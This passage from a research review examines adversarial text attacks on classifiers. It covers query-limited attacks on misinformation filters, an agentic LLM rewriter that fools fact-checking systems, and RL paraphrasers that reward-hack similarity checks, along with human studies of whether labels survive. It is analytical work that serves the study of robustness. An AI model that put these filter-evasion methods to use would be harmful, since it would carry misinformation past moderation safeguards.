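| Task and average length | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK, no ranking | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, 24 words | 36% (0.25) | 36% (0.25) | 75% (0.16) | 39% (0.24) |
| Fact checking, 41 words | 33% (0.24) | 20% (0.15) | 55% (0.30) | 34% (0.25) |
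| Rumours, 320 words | 7% (0.04) | 11% (0.05) | 22% (0.13) | 18% (0.15) |
| News, 709 words | 0% (0.00) | 20% (0.13) | 23% (0.21) | 13% (0.12) |

With no limit on queries, BERT-ATTACK changed the label of 90% of news articles, averaged over BODEGA's four victim classifiers. With a limit of 50 queries, it failed on every article, because it uses its queries to test which words matter and runs out before changing any. A version that picks words at random skips this testing and succeeds on 20%. Attacks that usually succeed in an ordinary benchmark may therefore pose little threat to a filter that limits queries, at least when the texts are long.

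TREPAT had the highest score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and victim. Its lead depends on the query limit, since TextTrojaners' method did better with 250 queries. The simple version's 75% on propaganda is less impressive than it looks because those texts had an average semantic similarity of only 0.41.

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful texts with those of the best rival attack, without knowing which was which. They judged that TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% of comparisons for propaganda, 66% for fact checking, 69% for rumours and 75% for news. They agreed on 75% of the texts they both rated. They also chose TREPAT's text as the more natural one slightly more often than the rival's on three tasks and less often on fact checking, but they agreed on only 63% of these choices, and guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

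These comparisons show only that TREPAT's texts kept their meaning better than the alternative's, not how many of them kept it. The alternative could change the meaning badly. For example, one original text said that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, has eight legs. BERT-ATTACK changed this to six legs, and TREPAT changed it to "eight hooves!"

### Ten queries and a yes or no

All these attacks use the victim's confidence score, which a real filter would rarely show to the person posting. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* tests an attack without that score. The attack is limited to 10 queries per claim, and each query returns only the victim's verdict of true or false. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the rewriter's instructions after each failure.

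The attack targets fact-checking systems that look up evidence before deciding. On a sample of 500 political statements, its success rates against three systems that use language models and web search were 40.3%, 30.4% and 20.0%, with the lowest rate against the most accurate system. Its success rate against an older system that matches keywords was 97.0%. Four older attacks, including TextFooler, reached at most 3.9% against the three modern systems. But those attacks need confidence scores, so they had to be developed on a stand-in classifier, while the new attack queried the real target. These success rates are based on automatic checks and can't be compared with BODEGA scores.

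The researchers considered reinforcement learning but rejected it because yes-or-no answers to 10 queries give too little information to learn from. Zang and colleagues' label-only attack learned from such answers, but it needed a head start and far more than 10 queries.

A rewrite had to pass two similarity thresholds and a GPT-4o check that the core assertion was unchanged. Human ratings of 200 other pairs of claims helped set the thresholds, but nobody rated the rewrites that fooled the systems. Those rewrites used more hedging words, such as "reportedly" and "might", which can change whether a claim is true. "The senator took a bribe" can be false while "The senator reportedly took a bribe" is true. In some of the successful attacks, the system may therefore have correctly labeled a claim whose meaning had changed.

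### What the simulations leave out

Unlike Zang and colleagues, who attacked commercial sentiment services, Przybyła's teams attacked classifiers they had trained themselves on public data. Przybyła and colleagues explain that testing a real platform could spread misinformation and would be illegal in most countries. They also kept TREPAT dependent on confidence scores so that platforms could use it to test their filters but attackers couldn't use it directly.

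BODEGA gives the attacker more control over the text than most people posting online would have. In the fact-checking task, the attacker can edit the Wikipedia passages as well as the claim, and in a rumour thread they can edit other people's replies. Przybyła and colleagues respond that people do vandalise Wikipedia and reply from anonymous accounts. Even so, an attacker who could change only their own words would probably succeed less often.

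Platforms also update their filters, which could make a policy like XARELLO's useless before it had saved enough work to justify training it. Many of ReinforceBug's texts fooled other classifiers too, so Przybyła and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples work only on the model they were made for is too strong.

Przybyła and colleagues suggest using classifiers to decide which posts human moderators should check first, since a person would easily notice many of the altered texts.

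## How a reward can be won without keeping the meaning

Nobody reads the altered texts during training. Training requires a reward for every attempt, and Roth and colleagues' paraphraser could write almost 300,000 paraphrases of film review extracts in one run. Having people label them all would be slow and expensive, so the rewards described so far either estimate meaning with automatic scores or ignore it. Wong recognised in 2017 that fooling the classifier wasn't enough, because a person should still give the rewritten text its original label, but Wong's reward measured similarity rather than whether the label stayed the same.

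An attack can therefore earn a high reward for a text that people would label differently from the original. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward measures success.

### Three edits under three rewards

Suppose a review reads "An amateurish film from a first-time director", and the classifier gives the correct label, negative, a probability of 0.98. An attack separately tries misspelling "amateurish", rephrasing the whole line faithfully, and replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which most readers would take as praise. The table scores each edit under three kinds of reward, using invented numbers. As before, R_A measures how well the text fools the classifier, R_S how close it is to the original in meaning, and R_L how close it is in spelling.

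| Edit | R_A | R_S | R_L | Weighted sum | Drop in confidence | Gate that catches the swap | Gate that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 0.53 | 10 | 10 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.58 | 10 | 10 |
| "Enthusiastic" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.56 | 0.93 | 0 | 10 |

The weighted sum is Vijayaraghavan and Roy's reward, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The swap, which reverses the review, gets the highest reward, at 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.21 = 1.56. All three edits fool the classifier, but the swap fools it most thoroughly, and that outweighs its lower similarity.

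Zang and colleagues' reward is the drop in the classifier's confidence, and the swap scores highest under it too. Adding the similarity terms cuts the swap's lead over the typo from 0.40 to 0.29 but slightly increases its lead over the faithful paraphrase, from 0.35 to 0.36, because the paraphrase changes more letters.

The typo would win under the weighted sum if the similarity proxy gave the swap an R_S below about 0.21, or if the attacker raised the weight on meaning from 0.5 to about 2.5. Raising the weight works here only because the proxy rates the swap as less similar than the typo. If it rated them equally, no weight on meaning would change the order. Vijayaraghavan and Roy acknowledge that poorly chosen weights can let the meaning drift, and say that the right choice depends on what the attack is for.

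### What gets through a gate

Roth and colleagues' reward works as a gate. A paraphrase earns nothing unless it passes all of these checks:

- a model trained to detect contradictions gives a probability below 0.2 that the paraphrase contradicts the original;
- the similarity between the two sentences' vectors is at least 0.8;
- another model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the paraphrase is acceptable English;
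- the two texts differ in length by no more than 30 characters;
- the paraphrase doesn't start or end with a linking contrast phrase, such as "however", unless the original does.

If the contradiction detector gives the "enthusiastic" version a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0, however thoroughly that version fools the classifier. If the detector gives it 0.1, the swap passes. Its similarity of 0.80 is just high enough, and it is only two characters longer than the original. The reward would be 35 × 0.93, or about 33, but it is capped at 10. The rewards for the typo and the faithful paraphrase are also capped at 10, so the policy gains nothing by choosing them over the swap.

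The gate could even favour the reversal, because the model that checks for acceptable English might reject the typo, which would then earn 0. On a review where the classifier is harder to fool, a faithful paraphrase might lower the classifier's confidence only from 0.98 to 0.93 and earn 1.75, while the swap would still earn 10.

A more accurate contradiction detector wouldn't necessarily prevent label changes. Roth and colleagues use the detector to preserve the label because they can't know the correct label of a new text. But two texts can deserve different labels without contradicting each other. For example, a film can be both amateurish and enthusiastic, but the first description suggests a negative review and the second a positive one.

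A stricter proxy would require each text to imply the other, which Kassem and Saad's mutual implication score tries to measure. "Amateurish" doesn't imply "enthusiastic", so the swap might score only 0.10 on mutual implication, compared with 0.95 for the typo. Under Kassem and Saad's equally weighted sum, the swap would earn about 0.53 and the typo 0.75. The choice of proxy can therefore matter more than whether the reward is a sum or a gate.

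### Tricks that appeared in training

Roth and colleagues had to adjust their reward repeatedly because the paraphraser kept earning it in ways they didn't want. They illustrate these failures with variations on one film review extract: "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The last column of the table gives the check that seems most likely to reject each variation.

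| Trick | Change to the extract | Characters added or removed | Most relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "fails to hit" becomes "hit" | −9 | contradiction |
| Double negative | "fails to fail to hit" | +8 | contradiction |
| Truncation | stops after "well-intentioned" | −43 | length |
| Very short text | "safe conduct." | −82 | length |
| Padding | adds "and" six times | +24 | acceptable English |
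| Phone numbers | adds the same number twice | +26 | acceptable English |
| Contrast phrases | adds "although" and "nonetheless" | +22 | contrast phrases |
| Rhetorical question | adds "but why?" | +11 | none |

Roth and colleagues added only two checks in response. One is a length check, meant to stop very short texts. The other bans contrast phrases at the start or end of a text, which can soften a verdict whatever the correct label is. The length check should also stop this truncation, but the padding and the phone numbers stay within its 30-character limit. Roth and colleagues accept that the checks couldn't filter everything perfectly.

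The trained paraphraser seems to get around the ban on contrast phrases. Roth and colleagues print eight of its beam search versions of a test extract saying that a film "suffers from unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of its own quirky hipness". Seven end in "but there is something" and the eighth in "but there is some". These endings soften the complaint much as "nonetheless" would, but they aren't linking phrases. Some of the printed versions may have failed to fool the classifier, but an ending is unlikely to become this common unless it often earned a reward.

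A clearer case comes from financial news. The trained paraphraser changed "In addition, the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs", which is labelled negative, to "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs". The labels in this dataset reflect how an investor would expect the news to affect the share price, and an investor told that the company will benefit could reasonably call the news positive. A company can cut jobs and benefit from it, so the new sentence doesn't contradict the original, and even a perfect contradiction detector would accept it.

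Roth and colleagues observe that the trained paraphraser inserts the same phrases into many texts, which they consider less desirable than tailoring each paraphrase to its original. One would expect this repetition if a few phrases reliably change the classifier's label and pass the checks.

### Why opposites get high similarity scores

Similarity models compare the vectors of whole sentences, but they can miss changes in meaning because of how single words are represented. *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016) explains that a word's vector reflects the contexts in which the word appears, and that antonyms tend to appear in similar contexts. For example, "dull" and "gripping" both often come before "film".

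Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how well eight newer general-purpose models handle negation. Cao took sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity and made a negated version of the first sentence in each. All the models gave a sentence and its negation a similarity between 0.6 and 1. In 51.57% of the pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence. The same happened in about 23% of the pairs rated above 0.8, which are near-paraphrases.

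Similarity models can give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings, partly because of what researchers have designed the models to measure. On the scale people used to rate sentence pairs, 0 means that the two sentences are about different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic, and 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. A sentence and its negation share their topic and nearly all their details, so a model that does well on ordinary pairs can still score them as close. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's matching network may have had a similar weakness. If its non-matching training pairs were mostly about different things, the network could have distinguished them from matching pairs by topic alone.

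The vectors contain information about negation, but only in a few of their numbers. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found that negating a sentence strongly affected 13 of the numbers in BERT's vectors, and replacing a word with its antonym strongly affected just over 20. Cosine similarity adds up the contributions of all the numbers, so a few large changes can have little effect on the total. Suppose a vector has 100 numbers of equal size and an antonym reverses the sign of five. The cosine is then (95 − 5) / 100 = 0.90, well above Roth and colleagues' threshold of 0.8.

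A small edit that reverses the meaning can get a higher similarity score than a faithful one. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" have a similarity of 0.96. When one is negated, the similarity rises to 0.98. This is a single pair, but *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) reports that similarity models tend to place a sentence closer to a version with an antonym than to a true paraphrase. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found the same pattern in a sample too small for a significance test. The invented scores for the amateurish film rated the paraphrase as more similar than the swap, so they made the proxy look more reliable than these findings suggest.

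Newer models handle opposites better. On a harder test, Cao's models had to pick the true paraphrase from three sentences that mixed negations and antonyms. Two older models from the same software library as Roth and colleagues' similarity model averaged 33.32%, no better than guessing. The eight newer models averaged 58.64%, and the best model, built on a large language model, reached 81.78%.

The models can also be made more sensitive to negation. Cao gave more weight to the parts of the vectors that respond to it, which raised the eight models' average from about 59% to 75% with 1,000 training examples. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) instead retrained two models, including BLEURT, which BODEGA uses to score meaning. But a model that recognises "not" may still miss a changed date or an added claim that the company will benefit.

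### Language models as judges

A large language model can judge whether the original and altered texts mean the same, or it can label the altered text as a person would. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label texts altered by five word-swapping attacks, none of which used reinforcement learning. In a separate test, ten volunteers labelled 50 texts from each attack on each of two film review datasets.

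| Texts | Original label kept, GPT-4o | Original label kept, people |
|---|---|---|
| Short film review extracts | 61–66% | 63–70% |
| IMDB reviews | 61–92% | 64–91% |

For each attack, GPT-4o and the volunteers kept the original label at rates within about four percentage points of each other, but they could have disagreed on many individual texts. If each kept the original label for 66 texts out of 100, they could disagree on as many as 68 of the 100. GPT-4o also labelled texts made with a lower query limit than those the volunteers saw, and it mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered extracts.

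The volunteers' answers are also evidence against relying on similarity scores. The short extracts altered by Guo and colleagues' own attack had an average similarity of 0.87 under the query limit used for the volunteers' test, but the volunteers gave the original label only 70.4% of the time. Guo and colleagues don't say how accurately the volunteers labelled unaltered extracts, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement.

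*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides a better test of agreement, because two people and a language model judged the same 150 examples. Cohen's kappa for whether the altered text was equivalent in meaning was 0.634 between the two people, and 0.680 and 0.639 between the model and each of them. By this measure, the model was about as reliable as another person. However, this question was about meaning, not a classifier's label.

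Other comparisons show less about whether people still read the same label. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text, GPT-4o gave rewritten texts average scores of 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Three people checked 300 pairs and found that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and still on topic, but a review can stay on topic while changing from negative to positive. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses ChatGPT alongside four human evaluators and cites a suggestion that language models can be more reliable than people. Label preservation is defined by what people answer, so a language model can only predict their answers, though it may be more reliable than people at judging grammar.

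Such a judge could agree with people less often once it is used in a reward, which is when the attack depends on it. The studies above measured agreement on texts that had not been optimized to get past the judge. During training, a policy can earn reward by exploiting any mistake the judge makes consistently.

### Whether imperfect proxies are good enough

Roth and colleagues accept that their checks are only proxies for human preferences, but argue that the reward can still work if unwanted behaviours stay limited. This is a reasonable standard. Their paraphraser does find harmless edits, such as replacing "tendency" with "trend" in "the tendency is towards more developed packaging", which changed the classifier's label from neutral to positive.

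Their own labelling test suggests that the unwanted behaviours were not very limited. Three of the authors judged texts that had passed all five checks, without knowing which method had produced each one. They found that 59% of the trained paraphraser's texts kept the original label, compared with 50% for the rival word-swapping search and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. About two in five of the trained paraphraser's apparent successes were therefore not adversarial examples.

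The perfect result for the untrained paraphraser suggests that the checks work well until a method selects texts for their effect on the classifier. The rival search did this without reinforcement learning and fared no better than the trained paraphraser. But the comparison with the untrained paraphraser isn't quite fair, because it had fooled the classifier on only 18 of the 41 originals. The other two methods were also judged on the remaining 23, where a faithful paraphrase may have been harder to find.

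The reply is more convincing from an attacker's point of view. With the settings used in the labelling test, the trained paraphraser fooled the classifier on about 80% of the financial fragments. If 59% of those successes kept their label, the true success rate would be roughly 47%, still more than double the untrained paraphraser's best rate of 21%. This estimate is rough because the attack usually finds several versions of each text. One may be valid even if others aren't, and an attacker could read them and choose a good one.

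However, the difference between 80% and 47% is large for anyone who wants to know how easily a classifier can be fooled, and the automatic checks do not detect it. Roth and colleagues suggest including real human preferences in the reward in future. That would probably mean training a model to predict people's judgements, and the policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes too.

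## What the attacks' own authors found when they asked people

Vijayaraghavan and Roy tested whether people still read the same label in 100 altered texts, drawn at random from those that had fooled the classifier. Three workers labelled the sentiment of each text, and 94.6% of their answers matched the original label. The workers also rated each text's similarity to its original from 0 (very different) to 3 (very similar), and the average was 1.916. Vijayaraghavan and Roy conclude that their changes preserve meaning and barely affect human judgement.

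Later checks on learned attacks produced much lower figures, and the design of this one makes 94.6% hard to interpret. The workers labelled sentiment, so the texts presumably all came from the film reviews, and nobody seems to have checked the rewritten news items. The workers were also shown the original, so someone who couldn't make out a garbled review could have copied the label from the original, which the recipient of a real attack wouldn't have. Vijayaraghavan and Roy don't say whether the workers chose a label before or after seeing the original, or how often workers label unaltered reviews correctly.

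### What 300 answers can show

The size of the sample is a smaller problem. If all 300 answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.946 × 0.054 / 300) = 0.013

and the usual 95% margin, about twice that, would be 2.6 percentage points. The true rate would then probably lie between 92.0% and 97.2%. But three answers about the same review are not independent, since a rewrite that reverses the verdict will tend to mislead all three workers. If the three always agreed, there would in effect be only 100 observations, with a margin of 4.4 points and a range from 90.2% to 99.0%. The right margin is somewhere between the two.

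Vijayaraghavan and Roy counted individual workers' answers rather than reviews that kept their label. The nearest whole number of matches is 284 out of 300, which leaves 16 mismatches. Three workers labeled each of the 100 reviews, so a review lost its original label by majority vote only if at least two of them didn't choose it. All 100 reviews kept their label if the mismatches fell on 16 different reviews, but eight lost it if the mismatches fell in pairs on the same reviews.

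With only two labels, a worker who guesses will be right half the time, so a 5.4% mismatch rate could come from workers guessing in about 11% of cases.

The check therefore supports only the claim that people who can see the original film review nearly always judge the generator's rewrite to have the same sentiment.

### How people label the unaltered texts

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had people label the original texts as well as the altered ones. Their attack uses no reinforcement learning. It has full access to the victim model and replaces words with the WordNet synonyms that move the text's vector furthest towards the boundary between two labels. They took 100 altered texts and the 100 originals from each of IMDB and AG's News, had five crowd workers label each text, and used the majority label.

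On IMDB, the workers labelled 92% of the originals and 90% of the altered reviews correctly. On AG's News, their accuracy fell from 90% to 81%.

If people match the official label on about 92% of untouched film reviews, the 94.6% match rate that Vijayaraghavan and Roy found on altered ones is about what they would have got if their workers had labelled the originals. Some of the workers may in fact have labelled originals.

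Meng and Wattenhofer's workers also rated the similarity of pairs of texts from 1 to 5, and some of the pairs were identical. Identical film reviews averaged only 4.13, or 78% of the way up the scale, perhaps because confirming that two long texts are the same is tedious. Altered reviews got 3.40, or 60% of the way up, and Vijayaraghavan and Roy's 1.916 is 64% of the way up their scale. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but 1.916 looks less poor given that people don't give full marks even to exact copies.

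The larger loss on news is surprising, since an edit should be less likely to change a news item's topic than a reviewer's verdict. One likely reason is that the attack replaced about 15% of the words in a news item but only 3% in a film review. Another is that Meng and Wattenhofer count a text as wrong when no label gets a majority, which can happen when five workers choose among four labels. Some of the nine lost points may therefore reflect confusion rather than agreement on a new label.

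Some of the edits certainly wouldn't change which topic a reader would choose. In one headline, the attack changed "slammer" to "jailhouse", and the classifier moved the story from Sci/Tech to Business.

Both differences are also uncertain. Treating the originals and altered texts as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the two-point fall on IMDB and 10 for the nine-point fall on news. The real margins are probably smaller because the altered texts came from the same originals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Vijayaraghavan and Roy's finding for film reviews also holds for their news items.

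### Raters who read as investors

In the blind labelling test by Roth and colleagues, 59% of the trained paraphraser's texts kept their label, compared with 50% for the word-swapping search and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. Three co-authors, one a native English speaker and two proficient, judged whether each text had the same sentiment as its original. They took an investor's point of view, following the instructions given to the Financial PhraseBank labellers, and the majority answer counted.

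The test used 41 originals, split roughly equally among positive, neutral and negative. The paraphraser can produce dozens of successful versions of each, too many to rate, so Roth and colleagues reduced them to about 6 to 12 per original. They used a program to turn every version into a vector and group similar ones, then sampled a few from each group. This gives the raters a varied selection, but a wording that appears twice can count as much as one that appears thirty times. The 59% therefore applies to this sample, and the share of all the attack's successful texts that kept their label could differ.

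The margin of error for the trained paraphraser's result depends on how often versions of the same original get the same result. If they always did, there would effectively be only 41 observations and the margin would be 15 points. With 300 independent texts, it would be less than 6 points. The word-swapping search produces one text per original, so its 50% also has a margin of about 15 points, and the trained paraphraser's nine-point lead could easily be due to chance.

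The gap between the trained and untrained paraphrasers is too large to be due to chance. But the perfect score comes from only 18 originals, and a method that keeps the label 85% of the time would still get 18 out of 18 about once in 20 tries.

Roth and colleagues warn that such rates vary a lot between papers, partly because some raters are stricter than others. Strictness matters when comparing papers, but it can't explain the 59%, because the same raters passed everything the untrained paraphraser wrote.

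### Discounting the success rates

The trained paraphraser's success rate falls to about 47% when multiplied by the share of its texts that kept their label (59%). The same correction lowers the word-swapping search's rate from 91.2% to 46%, which eliminates its lead of more than 11 points.

The trained paraphraser's best success rate, 88.1%, shouldn't be used in this calculation because it was measured on texts from ordinary beam search, while the raters saw texts from low-diversity beam search.

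Even with the right run, the multiplication gives only a rough estimate, because the success rate is a share of originals and the 59% is a share of texts. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 80 of 100 originals, with ten versions of each of the 80. If all ten versions keep the label for 47 originals and none do for the other 33, about 59% of the 800 texts are valid. The percentage is about the same if roughly six of the ten versions keep the label for every original. But the attack has a valid adversarial example for 47 originals in the first case and for all 80 in the second.

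An attacker who picks a working version at random would succeed about 47% of the time in both cases, and choosing by hand would help only in the second.

Roth and colleagues chose only originals that both the trained paraphraser and the search had attacked successfully, and they balanced the classes. The 41 originals were therefore not a random sample of the test set, and the share of labels kept could be different for the other fragments.

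The same correction makes little difference for Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator. It reduces the relative drop in accuracy on IMDB from 79% to about 75%, if we accept the 94.6% figure.

### Sentiment or meaning?

In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad report that 72% of their attack's texts were valid, but only 36 of the 100 altered SST-2 film review sentences they sampled came from that attack. Another 33 came from SCPN, which rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern, and 51.5% of those were valid. The other 31 came from StyleAdv, which imitates styles such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, and 32.2% of those were valid. Three raters judged each text, and the majority decided. The raters were apparently members of a university security lab, whom Kassem and Saad thank for help with the annotation.

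With 26 valid texts out of 36, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 84%. The new attack's lead over StyleAdv is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over SCPN could be. GPT-3.5 also rated 100 texts from each attack for similarity to the original. It gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to 52% of the new attack's texts and 45% of SCPN's, a much smaller gap.

It is also unclear what the raters were judging. Kassem and Saad write that the raters decided whether the sentiment matched the original. But in the appendix's instructions, the question is whether two sentences have the same meaning, and partial equivalence counts as a yes. In one worked example, a plain report that Rhode Island has passed a marriage equality law is marked as having the same meaning as a message congratulating the state, although only the message is openly favourable.

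A paraphrase can also keep the label but change the meaning. A reviewer in SST-2 complains about repeated ideas in films, but says that *The Bourne Identity* "proves that a fresh take is always possible". In the attack's version, the film proves that "you dont need to reinvent the wheel". Both sentences can pass as praise, but the original praises the film for being fresh and the new one praises it for not needing to be. A rater could reasonably decide that the two have the same sentiment but different meanings. The 72% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of texts that kept their label.

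Kassem and Saad didn't include the untrained paraphraser in this test, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made label changes more common. Zang and colleagues come closer to isolating that effect for word swaps. They had people judge whether altered texts kept their original label, and found no difference between their policy and the older searches. Each comparison gave both methods the same substitutes, so learning which ones to use apparently didn't make label changes more common. This doesn't show that either method preserved labels well, since both could have changed many.

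### Four hundred answers about twenty texts

In a test of a word-swapping attack for the hard-label setting, its developers asked 20 volunteers to label 20 altered film review extracts as positive or negative. The volunteers chose the original label 84.5% of the time. For two older attacks of the same kind, one of them TextHoaxer, the figures were 81.5% and 79.0%.

These percentages must be shares of answers, because 84.5% of 20 texts isn't a whole number. If every volunteer labelled every text, 84.5% is 338 answers out of 400. Having so many volunteers makes the result for each text reliable, but there are only 20 texts. If everybody changed their answer on one text, the total would move by 5 points, which is nearly the whole 5.5-point gap between the best and worst attacks. The volunteers also rated how similar the altered texts were to the originals. Nobody reports how they labelled the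 originals.

For some tasks, asking people for the label makes little sense. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) paraphrase whole sentences as well as single words, and one of their targets is a fake-news detector. In one example, they reword a story about a driver who stops at a burger restaurant during a police chase, and the detector changes its label from fake to real. Whether the story is fake depends on whether it happened, and readers can't tell that from the wording. They can only judge whether the new version makes the same claims. Lei and colleagues describe their human evaluation as a test of the texts' quality and semantic coherence.

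### Why the results differ so much

| Check | Task | Altered texts | Raters | Original visible | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayaraghavan and Roy | Film reviews | 100 | 3 workers per text | Yes | Not reported | 94.6% of answers |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | Film reviews | 100 | 5 workers per text | Apparently not | 92% | 90% of texts |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | News topics | 100 | 5 workers per text | Apparently not | 90% | 81% of texts |
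| Hard-label word swaps | Short film review extracts | 20 | 20 volunteers | Yes, to rate similarity | Not reported | 84.5% of answers |
| Kassem and Saad | Film review sentences | 36 | 3, apparently lab members | Yes | Not reported | 72% of texts |
| Roth and colleagues, trained | Financial news | Several for each of 41 originals | 3 co-authors | Yes | Not reported | 59% of texts |
| Roth and colleagues, word-swapping search | Financial news | 41 | 3 co-authors | Yes | Not reported | 50% of texts |
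| Roth and colleagues, untrained | Financial news | Versions of 18 originals | 3 co-authors | Yes | Not reported | 100% of texts |

Length probably accounts for a good part of the spread. Meng and Wattenhofer's IMDB reviews average 258 words, after the longest were cut to 600. Reviewers writing at that length tend to repeat their verdict, so one misleading swap does little to change how people read the review. Roth and colleagues used texts of at most 32 tokens, in which a single word may determine the whole sentiment. But length can't be the only reason. People gave the hard-label extracts, which average about 20 words, their original label 84.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues' volunteers also read short film review extracts with swapped words, but gave them the original label only 63% to 70% of the time.

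Whether people give the same label also depends on which labels they can choose from. When "net sales decreased" becomes "net sales were limited to", an investor might call the new sentence neutral, but a rater who had to choose between positive and negative would probably still choose negative, the original label.

The wording of the question also matters. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's workers chose a label for the altered text, so they could overlook a softened complaint and still get the label right. Roth and colleagues' raters had to say whether the sentiment had changed, which prompted them to look for differences. The judges in the InCrediblAE contest answered an even stricter question, about meaning.

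The victim models may also have affected how much the attacks had to change the text. Vijayaraghavan and Roy attacked small networks that a few misspellings can fool, and people still read a misspelt "terrible" as an insult. Roth and colleagues attacked pretrained language models, and their check for acceptable English may have ruled out typos as an easy alternative to changing the text's meaning.

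These differences occur together, so readers can't tell from the table how much each one contributes. Comparisons within a single check are safer, and only Roth and colleagues compared a paraphraser before and after reinforcement learning. A better test would have the same people label the originals and the paraphraser's texts from before and after training, without seeing any altered text next to its original.

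## What independent relabelling found

Several research teams have asked people to judge the output of attacks that other researchers built. These teams had less reason than the developers to hope for a good result, and most asked the same questions about several attacks. None of these attacks uses reinforcement learning. Most swap single words, though the largest test also includes misspellings. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator or Roth and colleagues' paraphraser, but more direct evidence about learned attacks that choose replacement words from similar lists.

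### Same label, same meaning, unnoticed change

Papers often treat three separate questions as one: whether readers give an altered text its original label, whether they think its meaning is unchanged, and whether they notice something wrong with the wording. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports that volunteers gave 77% of altered AG's News items their original label, and concludes that most of its adversarial examples are "humanly imperceptible". But the volunteers could have noticed every change and still known which topic an item belonged to.

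Which question matters depends on what the attacker wants. An insult with an obvious typo still hurts if it gets past a filter. A fake customer review has to look as if a customer wrote it, and a false news story has to keep the claim its author wanted to spread.

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked 378 adults all three questions. The texts were film reviews and Yelp reviews of at most 50 words, and the altered ones came from nine word-swapping attacks on DistilBERT. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time. They labelled each as positive or negative, rated its grammar and clarity, and guessed whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts next to their originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 for "no" to 4 for "yes".

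| Attack | Source of replacements | Correct label | Meaning kept (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | word vectors | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | word vectors | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | word vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | word vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | language model | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
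| PSO | sememes | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| All nine | | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | | 88.8% | | 21.4% |

People labelled texts from the Kuleshov attack, named after its lead developer, almost as accurately as unaltered ones, but they found 64% of them suspicious and rated their meaning as only partly preserved. The results for BAE were almost the opposite. It raised less suspicion than any other attack except FGA, yet people labelled its texts correctly only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. BAE uses a language model to choose words that fit the sentence, but a word that fits can still reverse the text's verdict.

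Dyrmishi and colleagues write that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. For the four attacks that use word vectors, the difference from unaltered texts wasn't statistically significant.

The suspicion figures probably overstate how often an ordinary reader would notice that a text had been altered. The questionnaire began by explaining what a computer-altered text was, so participants were looking for one. Even then, they correctly classed only about 69% of texts as altered or unaltered, and they picked out 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected. Changing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear, but it didn't make people mislabel it more often.

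### A grammar result that looks reversed

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that people saw grammar errors in 38.9% of the altered texts. The researchers were surprised that people suspected only 44.6% of the texts with errors but 73.0% of those without.

The most likely explanation is a coding mistake. The questionnaire asked whether the text followed the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, then 38.9% is the share of texts that people found grammatical, and they suspected the ungrammatical texts more. Two other results also make more sense if the answers were reversed. In the published figures, people reported fewer errors when an attack had changed more words. BERT-ATTACK also had the lowest error rate of the nine attacks when people read its texts without the originals, but the highest when they compared the two.

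With the coding reversed, the published figures imply that people found errors in about 44% of the altered texts and were unsure about another 17%.

### Why the source of the words matters

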